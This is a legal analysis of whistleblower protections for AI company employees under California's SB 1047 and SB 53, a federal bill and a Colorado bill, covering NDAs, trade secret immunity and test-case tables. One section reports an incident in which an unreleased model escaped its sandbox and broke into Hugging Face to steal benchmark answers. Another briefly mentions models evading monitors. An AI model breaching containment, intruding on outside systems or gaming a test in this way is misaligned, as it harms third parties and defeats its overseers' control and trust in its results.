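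Under section 1107.1(a) of SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An early draft mentioned only a "rule, regulation, or policy", and LawAI warned that this wording probably wouldn't cover an individual NDA that wasn't part of a wider company policy. Because the enacted ban also covers enforcement, it helps employees who signed an NDA before the law took effect.

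Section 1107.1(b) also bars a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5, which covers violations of law but not lawful dangers. Subsection (b) omits the word "enforce", so it doesn't clearly help someone who signed an NDA in 2024.

If an evaluator is almost certain that a lawful model will help someone kill 30 people, but no more, SB 53 doesn't stop the company from firing the evaluator for warning about it or from enforcing an NDA. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on public policy grounds, but the evaluator couldn't count on that. Product engineers probably aren't covered employees under SB 53, so the law also leaves a company free to have them promise not to tell the Attorney General about a lawful catastrophic risk.

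Under the U.S. Senate text of the federal bill, the rights it creates "may not be waived or altered" by a contract, a company policy or the conditions of a job, though the bill doesn't forbid any contract. A company also couldn't force a retaliation claim into private arbitration. Bullock and Arnold think the bill clearly resolves the NDA problem, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* likewise interprets it as overriding nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements.

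The bill's wording is a little less clear than that. It protects people from discrimination in the terms of their work or "post-employment". A company could argue that suing a former employee for breach of contract is not discrimination in either, and that an NDA doesn't waive anyone's right to complain of retaliation. The employee would answer that a contract alters a right if it makes people pay damages for using it. The employee should win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by forbidding companies to enforce such contracts, as SB 53 does.

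None of the three texts would stop a company from banning public criticism. Even if OpenAI had exempted reports to officials from its 2024 exit agreements, it could still have forbidden departing staff to tell a journalist that a lawful model was dangerous.

### Why the Silenced No More Act doesn't help

California already restricts nondisclosure agreements through its Silenced No More Act, which legislators passed in its present form in 2021. Counsel Stack's *California § 12964.5* bars employers from using a separation agreement to ban disclosure of "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". That phrase covers any conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The act doesn't limit who may receive the information, so an employee can describe harassment to a newspaper.

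The act doesn't help an employee who wants to warn about a lawful danger. It expressly lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. It also requires some contracts to include a sentence saying that employees may discuss conduct they "have reason to believe is unlawful". An evaluator who read that sentence could easily conclude that they had to keep quiet about a model that was dangerous but lawful.

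| | Effect on the company's contract | Permitted recipients | Does it cover lawful dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The company may not use or enforce terms that prevent a report | Two state officials | Yes, unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| SB 53, section 1107.1(a) | The company may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a report | The Attorney General, federal authorities, certain colleagues | Yes, catastrophic risks |
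| SB 53, section 1107.1(b) | The company may not enter into a contract that prevents a report | Government agencies, certain colleagues | No |
| Federal bill | The contract can't waive or alter the employee's rights | Federal officials and agencies, Congress, certain colleagues | Yes, if someone failed to respond appropriately |
| Silenced No More Act | The employee can ignore the term | Anyone | No |

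### The gap in trade secret immunity

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples, and details of safety tests might qualify too. LawAI notes that employees who wrongfully disclose trade secrets can face lawsuits or even criminal charges. That liability comes from state and federal statutes, so canceling an NDA doesn't remove it.

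The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under section 1833(b) of Title 18, excerpted in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Employees, contractors and consultants may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, welcomed the act as "a significant whistleblower-based reform law" in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2016). The older exception had covered only reports of suspected violations to government bodies with authority over those violations. Congress extended it to reports made to attorneys but kept the requirement of a suspected violation. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous but its developer is obeying the law doesn't suspect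 a violation, so the immunity for confidential reports doesn't apply.

Evaluators can reduce their legal risk by leaving secrets out of a warning. They can tell the Attorney General that a model guides novices through making a nerve agent, and withhold the model's weights and the exact prompts they used. But officials may not take a warning seriously without technical evidence, and an evaluator who has to show that a danger is "specific" has a reason to include more detail.

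An evaluator would be safer reporting a legal violation along with the danger, and SB 53's transparency rules have made violations easier to find at large developers. But if the evaluator reports a breach of the company's safety framework mainly out of fear of the model, the company might argue that the disclosure was not made "solely" to report a violation. A court should distinguish the evaluator's motive from the purpose of the disclosure, though it might not extend the immunity to technical details that matter only to the danger.

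California's Section 1102.5, as FindLaw reproduces it, doesn't apply to company rules that protect trade secret information, or to action against employees who violate that information's confidentiality, and CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* describes both exemptions to employers. Section 1107.1(a) has no such exception. A covered employee who sends the Attorney General trade secrets to prove a catastrophic risk may therefore have better protection against dismissal than someone who sends them to prove an ordinary crime. In a trade secret lawsuit, however, the employee who reports the crime is better protected, because only that employee clearly has federal immunity.

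The covered employee could argue that such a lawsuit is retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. That might defeat a claim under California's trade secret law. A federal claim is harder to defeat, since a state can't normally override federal law. The employee could cite the 2016 act's provision that its new civil claims shouldn't be read "to preempt any other provision of law". But the company would reply that leaving SB 53 in force doesn't make it a defense to a federal claim, and neither statute settles whether it is one.

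### Could "any lawful act" cost a whistleblower their protection?

The federal bill could make the problem worse, because it forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information. Suppose an evaluator gives a member of Congress confidential test methods to show that a lawful model is dangerous. The company could argue that, because the evaluator didn't suspect a violation, the disclosure broke trade secret law and so wasn't a lawful act. If a judge agreed, the company could fire the evaluator and sue them. Neither SB 1047 nor section 1107.1 limits its protection to "lawful" acts.

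The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, also refers to a "lawful act". The phrase does less harm there because those whistleblowers report suspected violations, and the trade secret immunity covers them if they do so in confidence. Grassley's bill uses the same phrase but also protects reports that the immunity doesn't cover.

The evaluator could argue that Congress wouldn't protect warnings about lawful dangers and then withdraw the protection when a warning included evidence. This is persuasive, although a company could respond that many warnings don't need trade secrets. The evaluator could also argue, less persuasively, that anyone who reports a failure to respond to a danger is reporting a suspected violation of law, because the bill calls that failure an "AI violation". But the bill only gives the failure that name and doesn't prohibit it.

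Supporters of AI whistleblower legislation seem to want a clearer rule. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists the principle that whistleblowers may share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies "without violating employment contracts", and recommends Grassley's bill. The bill's ban on waivers partly implements that principle, but the bill doesn't mention trade secrets. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity in section 1833(b) to any confidential report that the bill protects.

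### Companies' fears about their secrets

Companies have good reason to want limits on which disclosures the law protects. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a competitor's weights and research by hiring someone with access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

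The usual reply is that the three texts protect only reports to officials and, under SB 53 and the federal bill, reports to suitable people inside the company. An internal report reveals little if the recipient already has access to the information. A report to the government creates some risk of a leak, but much less risk than publication.

This reply is weakest for the federal bill, which protects reports to any member of Congress but doesn't require the member's office to keep them confidential. LawAI suggests legislators could address such concerns by protecting only reports to a designated office or hotline that can handle sensitive information. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but a whistleblower would have no other protected way to report the danger if the office ignored the warning.

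Gitau and colleagues instead want Congress to protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Federal employees already have the right to take most warnings directly to the public, although Gitau and colleagues call such disclosure unprecedented in the United States. Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won protection for what she told a newspaper about the number of officers on a parkway. A private company's trade secrets need more protection than staffing numbers, however, and the proposal excludes only classified information. If Congress adopted it, supporters could no longer answer companies' objections by pointing to the short list of recipients.

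### An unenforceable promise can still keep someone quiet

Sayidali and colleagues object that the federal proposals help only people who have already spoken. A researcher still deciding whether to call a regulator may not know that an NDA is unenforceable, or may lack the money to prove it. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for AI employees, warns that court decisions don't give them "a blanket license to ignore NDA's" and advises them to consult an attorney first.

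*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives some support to this argument. Specialists told GAO that broad NDAs can deter employees even when courts probably wouldn't enforce them, and some said legal fees deter people too. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates fraud and unfair competition, said some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate or limited their cooperation because of an NDA. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

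This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. GAO interviewed officials and six organizations it chose for their experience, but didn't survey employees. Sayidali and colleagues somewhat overstate the evidence by presenting the specialists' view as GAO's own finding.

SB 53 may have a loophole for notification clauses. It bans contracts that "prevent" a protected report, and a company could argue that a duty to notify it first only delays the report. The federal bill might avoid this loophole, because such a duty arguably "alters" the employee's right to go straight to the government.

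Securities law has a broader rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, in the text FindLaw gives, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from telling the commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement. The commission can penalize a company for an agreement that obstructs reports even if the agreement never silenced anyone. GAO counts 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede whistleblowers between 2011 and November 2024, with 11 in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. The largest penalty was $18 million.

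Gitau and colleagues propose a similar ban for AI companies. It would prohibit imposing, maintaining or enforcing an agreement that employees could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses lawyers' dispute over whether the commission had the authority to adopt Rule 21F-17. Congress would avoid that dispute by putting the ban in the statute.

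It would also need to choose an agency to enforce the ban. Under Grassley's bill, the complaint has to come from a person who claims to have suffered a violation, and someone too frightened of an NDA to speak is unlikely to file one. The bill sends complaints to the Department of Labor, but GAO reports that the department's whistleblower program doesn't act directly against restrictive NDAs unless employers use them to retaliate. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It forbids some contracts from the moment an employee signs them, but section 1107.1 sets no penalty for writing one and doesn't require any agency to look for them.

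SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, which the federal bill doesn't. The 2016 trade secret act also requires a notice, but that notice concerns reports of suspected violations. A ban like the one Gitau and colleagues propose would help employees who don't know the law, because a company could violate the ban by writing an overbroad NDA, before anyone had to decide whether a particular danger met the legal definition.

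## Which warnings does each definition miss, and would another wording do better?

Whether a company can fire an employee for a warning, or enforce an NDA against them, depends on whether the danger fits the legal definition. Seven test cases show how SB 1047, SB 53 and the federal bill differ in practice.

Each case involves a safety evaluator at a large California AI company that all three texts would cover. The evaluator has good evidence and takes it to a suitable government official. Managers have known about the problem for weeks and done little, which should satisfy the federal bill's requirement of a failure "to appropriately respond". "Yes" means the text would protect the report.

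| Warning | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model gives expert help with biological weapons after a little jailbreaking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives expert help with conventional bombs that could kill 200 people | Probably | No | Yes |
| A model helps hackers shut down California's power grid, with a human directing every step | Yes | No, unless the model could also do it unsupervised | Yes |
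| A chatbot worsens some users' psychosis | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Weak security could let thieves take a leading model's weights | Yes, as a violation | Only if the company breaks its own framework or a theft could lead to a catastrophe | Yes |
| A model could break out of a test and enter another company's systems | Possibly, as a violation | Only if the company breaks its own framework or the escape could be catastrophic | Probably |
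| The company is racing toward AI that nobody can control | No | Probably not | Probably not |

### Weapons and cyberattacks

LawAI uses the bioweapon case to show what California's general whistleblower law misses. In this case, a company releases a model even though internal tests show that it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. All three texts would protect a warning about this. SB 1047 would also have made the release illegal if the risk was unreasonable.

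The company's best defense under the California texts would be that the model only repeats published science. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), excluded harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere. Its SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, and doesn't mention ordinary people. A method in an obscure specialist journal might therefore count as public under SB 53 but not under SB 1047. The federal bill has no such exclusion. An evaluator can often avoid the dispute by showing what the model adds. If the model works out why a novice's experiment failed, probably no published paper contains the same answer.

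SB 53 also requires the help to be "expert-level". A model that gets a novice through only the easier half of the work might not qualify, but it could still have "materially enabled" an attack under SB 1047 and be a substantial danger under the federal bill.

LawAI criticized an early draft of SB 53 using the example of a model that gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional bombs and using them in terrorist attacks, while the company lies publicly about its test results. Legislators later rewrote the definition, but under the enacted text this danger still isn't a catastrophic risk, whether the bomb could kill 200 people or 2,000. A conventional bomb isn't a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the bomber is a person rather than an unsupervised model. The law would therefore protect an evaluator who reported the lie only if the lie also misrepresented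 the company's compliance with its safety framework.

The evaluator could have made two arguments under SB 1047. The first is that the bill's list of critical harms included mass casualties from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be "aiding and abetting" certain crimes if a human did it. The company could reply that the bomber oversees the model by asking it questions. The second argument, based on the catch-all for harms "of comparable severity", would have been safer, since a bomb that kills 200 people is about as grave as a chemical attack that kills 200. Anthropic wanted to delete the catch-all, which would have left the evaluator with only the first argument.

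The type of weapon doesn't matter under the federal bill. But a court could doubt that the model adds much danger if anyone can find equally good instructions with a search engine, so the evaluator should compare the model's instructions with search results.

SB 1047 covered the attack on the power grid whether the model carried it out itself or helped hackers by "providing precise instructions". But it defined critical infrastructure by the effect of its loss "in the state", so a warning about an attack that affected only Texas would have had to fall under the catch-all.

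SB 53 excludes cyberattacks that a human meaningfully oversees, so protection for a warning can depend on how a future attacker will use the model, which an evaluator can't know. If the model can carry out a whole attack alone, the evaluator can still report the risk that some attackers would run it unsupervised. On that reading, the exclusion mainly affects warnings about models that still need a person's help.

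### Psychosis and stolen weights

Gantt imagines an employee disclosing that some AI models can induce emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. Gantt concludes that this would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but would "certainly" be a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill.

"Certainly" is too strong, because a company could argue that psychosis has many causes, or that it responded appropriately by adding a message that tells distressed users to seek help. But an evaluator would have a strong claim if they had internal data showing that crises were more common among the heaviest users and that managers had rejected a fix. The Federal Circuit's test is easier to meet when a warning concerns harm that has already begun.

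SB 53 excludes both this warning and one about chatbots and suicide because neither harm comes from a single incident of a listed kind. SB 1047 had no single-incident rule, so deaths among many users might have added up to mass casualties. The evaluator would still have had to show that the model's conduct would be a crime if a human did it, or that the harm was comparable to the other disasters on the list. Psychotic episodes that didn't lead to many deaths would have been unlikely to meet either test.

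In the case of the poorly protected weights, unlike the usual case, the employee may not need to show a danger at all. SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a large model, to adopt reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against "advanced persistent threats" (skilled and well-funded attackers). Weak security would have been a violation that the evaluator could have reported. The U.S. Senate bill similarly protects reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI.

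Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it secures "unreleased model weights", and must follow that framework. If the company promises in its framework that only a few named engineers can reach the weights, but hundreds of employees have access, the evaluator can report a breach. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", a breach is much harder to show. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their employees would have to explain how a theft could lead to a catastrophe.

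### The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model, with its guardrails turned off, could exploit software vulnerabilities. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) connects the test to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that university researchers had built from real vulnerabilities. The model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving the test as intended.

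Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unusually automated attack had breached some of its systems. It reported the attack to the police but didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

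An employee who wanted to prevent this would have had to speak before the test. They could have warned that the company was asking a model to find holes in software while relying on software to contain it, and they could have identified the model, the date of the test and the missing guardrails. They couldn't have named the flaw the model would use to escape because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, nobody knew about it.

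That is probably specific enough for the federal bill. Showing that the danger was substantial would be harder, since the break-in did limited damage. The employee could argue that a court should judge their belief by what they knew when they made the report, and that nobody could have been sure the model would break into a system where it could do so little harm. The employee would also need evidence that managers knew about the weak containment and failed to fix it.

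To report the danger itself under SB 53, the employee would need evidence that an escape could be catastrophic. Reporting a breach of the company's safety framework is more promising. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the company promised stronger isolation in its framework than the test had, the employee could report the breach without showing that an escape could be catastrophic. This works only if the framework covers the model, and it need not cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

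SB 1047's main ban wouldn't have applied to the test, because it exempted the "reasonable evaluation" of a model. But developers would have had to follow their own safety protocols during testing too, so an employee could have reported a failure to follow the containment protocol. The bill would have helped more after the escape. Developers would have had to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, and an employee could have reported a failure to do so. Under SB 53, a loss of control triggers a duty to report only if it causes death or bodily injury.

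### The fear of a race toward uncontrollable AI

Gantt recounts that in June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. None of the three texts would clearly protect an employee who gave the government only that warning. SB 1047 required the warning to concern a model that poses a risk. SB 53 comes a little closer, since it covers the development of a model and lists the evasion of human control, but it also requires a specific danger and a foreseeable, material risk. The federal bill would probably exclude the warning as too speculative, "for better or worse", as Bullock and Arnold put it.

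There is a good case for this exclusion. An insider's warning is most valuable when it contains information that outsiders lack, and people outside AI companies can and often do make the same argument. A law that protected every employee who thought the company's strategy was reckless would also cover a large share of ordinary disagreements about how fast to work. But the drawback is serious, because evidence that an AI is uncontrollable might become specific only when it's too late to act.

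Employees can partly solve this problem by reporting the evidence behind their fear. An evaluator might say that the company will start training a more capable model next month, that the current one evaded its monitors in several tests, and that managers have canceled the planned safeguards. A warning this specific could qualify under the federal bill, and under SB 53 if the evaluator could also explain how a loss of control might lead to a catastrophe.

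### Four other wordings

Legislators and advocates have proposed several alternatives. The table applies three of them to the same warnings.

| Warning | Plain "substantial and specific danger" | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, by any route | Colorado's amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-directed attack on the grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
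| Chatbot psychosis | Yes | Only if harms to different users count together | Probably, if it leads to physical injuries |
| Weak protection of weights | Only if a theft would be dangerous | Only if a theft could be catastrophic | Only if a theft would be dangerous |
| Break-out from a test | Probably | Only if the escape could be catastrophic | Probably |
| Race toward uncontrollable AI | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly |

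A plain "substantial and specific danger" rule would give almost the same results as the federal bill. It is close to Ganz and Koch's first choice, which is to cover dangers to public health and safety whatever their cause, as New York does. Because it drops the federal bill's response requirement, an employee could report a danger on the day they discovered it. But the rule wouldn't protect an engineer who found weak security around a model that wasn't dangerous, so Congress would need to keep the separate clause on security lapses. Judges could also still dismiss a possible catastrophe as too improbable.

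In their AI Whistleblower Initiative guide, Ganz and Koch describe a second option for legislators as "a lower bar". It would keep SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion but drop the list of ways a disaster could happen. This would fix SB 53's clearest mistakes, since a bomb that could kill 200 people and a human-directed attack that could cost $2 billion would both qualify. Their wording covers a risk that a model "could" contribute to such harm, where SB 53 uses "will", and it doesn't mention SB 53's condition that the harm come from a single incident. If legislators left that condition out, the chatbot case might qualify once there were more than 50 serious injuries.

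However, the numerical threshold excludes small harms, not speculation, since people who fear that AI will kill everyone are predicting far more than 50 deaths. Without a list of causes, only the words "foreseeable" and "material" would prevent the law from protecting disclosures of a general fear about an AI race. A legislature that chose this option should keep SB 53's requirement of a specific danger, or something like it.

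California's expert group raised a third possibility in its draft report, which seemed to protect warnings about lawful risks only if the conduct broke company policy. Protection would then depend on what each company had written. The first warning would be protected if the company had a policy on biological weapons, but a company with no policy on mental health could fire the evaluator who warned about psychosis. Bullock and Arnold warned that companies with a reason to keep their policies weak might also take more risks.

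The rule's attraction is its clarity, since an evaluator could quote the sentence that the company had broken. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting information about broken *public* commitments, illegal conduct and significant risks to public welfare. This would keep the clarity while avoiding most of the harm, because a company couldn't remove all protection by promising nothing. To show why the other two categories matter, the paper describes a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. By that logic, employees of a company that made no commitments would have had nothing to report. SB 53 already protects reports of certain dangers as well as reports of breaches of a published framework.

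Colorado's *House Bill 25-1212* (2025) used more open wording. As introduced in February 2025, it protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported, or threatened to report, a "substantial risk to public safety or security", which it did not define. On March 4, the House Judiciary Committee voted 5–4 for an amendment that defined this as a risk that a model "could cause or materially enable death, bodily injury, or damage to property". The amended definition set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

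Colorado's wording would have covered the bombs and the human-directed cyberattack, which SB 53 misses. A warning based on a general fear of a race would also have been more likely to qualify than under the federal bill, because the risk had to be substantial but did not have to be specific. The worker would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that their information indicated such a risk.

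The amended wording also had gaps. Representative Yara Zokaie wanted the definition to include financial harm and violations of privacy, according to The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*. Zokaie was right that the definition missed financial harm. If an AI agent could steal $2 billion, SB 53 would count the "loss" of property, but Colorado's definition mentioned only damage. The amendment also stated that the bill didn't permit trade secret disclosures that federal law prohibits. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations of law, so a worker who reported a lawful danger would have had to leave out the company's trade secrets.

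The committee approved the bill 7–3, but the full House repeatedly postponed its next vote (Colorado General Assembly, *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The bill died on May 8 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *HB 25-1212 Fiscal Note*, 2025).

### A number or an open standard?

Business groups asked California legislators for a bright line, but a casualty threshold provides one only when the danger is far above or below it, as with a highly contagious pathogen or a risk to one person. Evaluators have to estimate casualties before a disaster happens. If their estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of three, a danger that would kill 50 people could produce any estimate from about 17 to 150. Employees whose estimates fall in that range can't know whether the danger is above or below the threshold.

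An open standard leaves employees uncertain in other cases, chiefly when a disaster is unlikely but would be enormous. A numerical threshold, however, adds uncertainty that has little to do with the strength of their evidence. Two evaluators with the same alarming test results could get different answers about whether they are protected because one imagined the attack in a theater and the other in a stadium.

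How much a vague definition could hurt companies depends largely on the penalties. Rachel Beck, executive director of the Colorado Competitive Council, told the House committee that the bill had "a pretty punitive remedy for a bill that's written so broadly", The Sum & Substance reported. Workers could have recovered lost pay or $10,000, whichever was greater, but could have won punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted with malice or reckless indifference to their rights. A company that honestly misread an unclear definition should not have owed punitive damages. But the version that left the committee no longer explicitly exempted companies that made good-faith efforts to comply, which made Beck's complaint more reasonable.

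Other opponents raised objections that a clearer definition of danger wouldn't have resolved. Michael McReynolds, speaking for Governor Jared Polis's administration, testified that the definition of a foundation model could cover many applications that pose "no conceivable threat to public safety", according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. That objection was weak because the bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training within a year, which its sponsors thought would be about ten companies. Workers would also have nothing substantial to report about a harmless application.

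McReynolds also warned that AI companies might move their work out of Colorado. Meghan Dollar of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce worried similarly about investment and wanted an administrative process instead of lawsuits. Fear of relocation is an objection to one state acting alone, whatever wording it chooses, and a federal law would largely answer it. OpenAI, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce likewise opposed SB 53 as a whole because they preferred a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. They opposed it even though it has a high numerical threshold.

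Companies have a stronger interest in avoiding unfounded reports, which take time to investigate and may reveal confidential information. An open standard would probably bring more reports about modest dangers, some of them wrong. But a mistaken warning about a pandemic would easily meet a threshold of 50 deaths, and it could disrupt a company far more than a mistaken warning about one user.

Colorado's bill dealt with bad reports more directly, by denying protection to workers who disclosed information they knew to be false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Legally, this may add little to requiring reasonable cause. But companies would still know that a malicious employee gets no protection, and the wording wouldn't exclude an honest one who expects 40 deaths. It would also help if the agencies that receive reports could recognize weak ones quickly, and Ganz and Koch recommend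 that these agencies have ready access to technical AI experts.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the fear of whistleblowers sharing trade secrets "may be overblown", since there are few examples of this and a finding of substantial risk may not be a secret. The small number of examples is only modestly reassuring, because AI companies hold unusually valuable secrets and few whistleblowers have come from them so far. The second argument is more persuasive, because a warning can often leave out the company's secrets.

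The harm from missing a real warning is harder to measure. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5 percent. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, in a field that the government already regulates closely. Unlike a dangerous model, fraud leaves financial records and breaks a known law. But if insiders are that useful where regulators have audits and mandatory filings, they are probably at least as useful where the government knows much less.

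Some people who usually oppose AI regulation accept this reasoning. Bullock and Arnold report that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball reacted favorably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the effort in Congress to block state AI laws, helped introduce the House version of Grassley's bill. Their support doesn't settle the choice of wording. Casado and Ball were responding to bills like the early SB 53, which had a threshold of 100 casualties. Obernolte backed an open standard in 2025, but the broader draft he released a year later left out the clause on dangers.

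Poppy Alexander, a whistleblower lawyer who testified for Colorado's bill, worries that legislators will protect whistleblowers instead of regulating AI. In *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), Alexander argues that this puts enormous pressure on individuals, who may become the only obstacle to reckless development. The argument also counts against a narrow definition. Where few rules govern AI, employees will seldom have a violation to report, and anyone whose warning falls below the threshold has no other protection.

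If legislators had to choose one rule, the open standard would be better. It covers more of the seven cases, and its demand for a specific danger excludes speculation more effectively than a number does. Its main weakness is the unlikely catastrophe, and a number could help there if it added to the open standard instead of limiting it. A statute could protect an employee who reasonably believes that an identified model, plan or practice poses either of the following:

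- a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security;
- a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, by any route, even if the disaster is unlikely or distant.

The first clause would protect an evaluator who expects a bomb to kill 30 people, and the second would protect one who sees a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths. Together they would cover warnings about the weapons, the human-directed cyberattack and the chatbot, and probably the escape from a test. The general fear of a race would qualify only once the employee could connect it to a particular model or plan. Warnings about weak protection of model weights would still need a clause like the one in Grassley's bill.

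Companies would object that this is broader than either rule alone, and courts would still have to decide how small a "material" risk can be. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by telling judges to consider both the probability of a disaster and the number of people it could harm, much as they already do in negligence cases. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths would then clearly qualify, while a one-in-a-billion chance would not.
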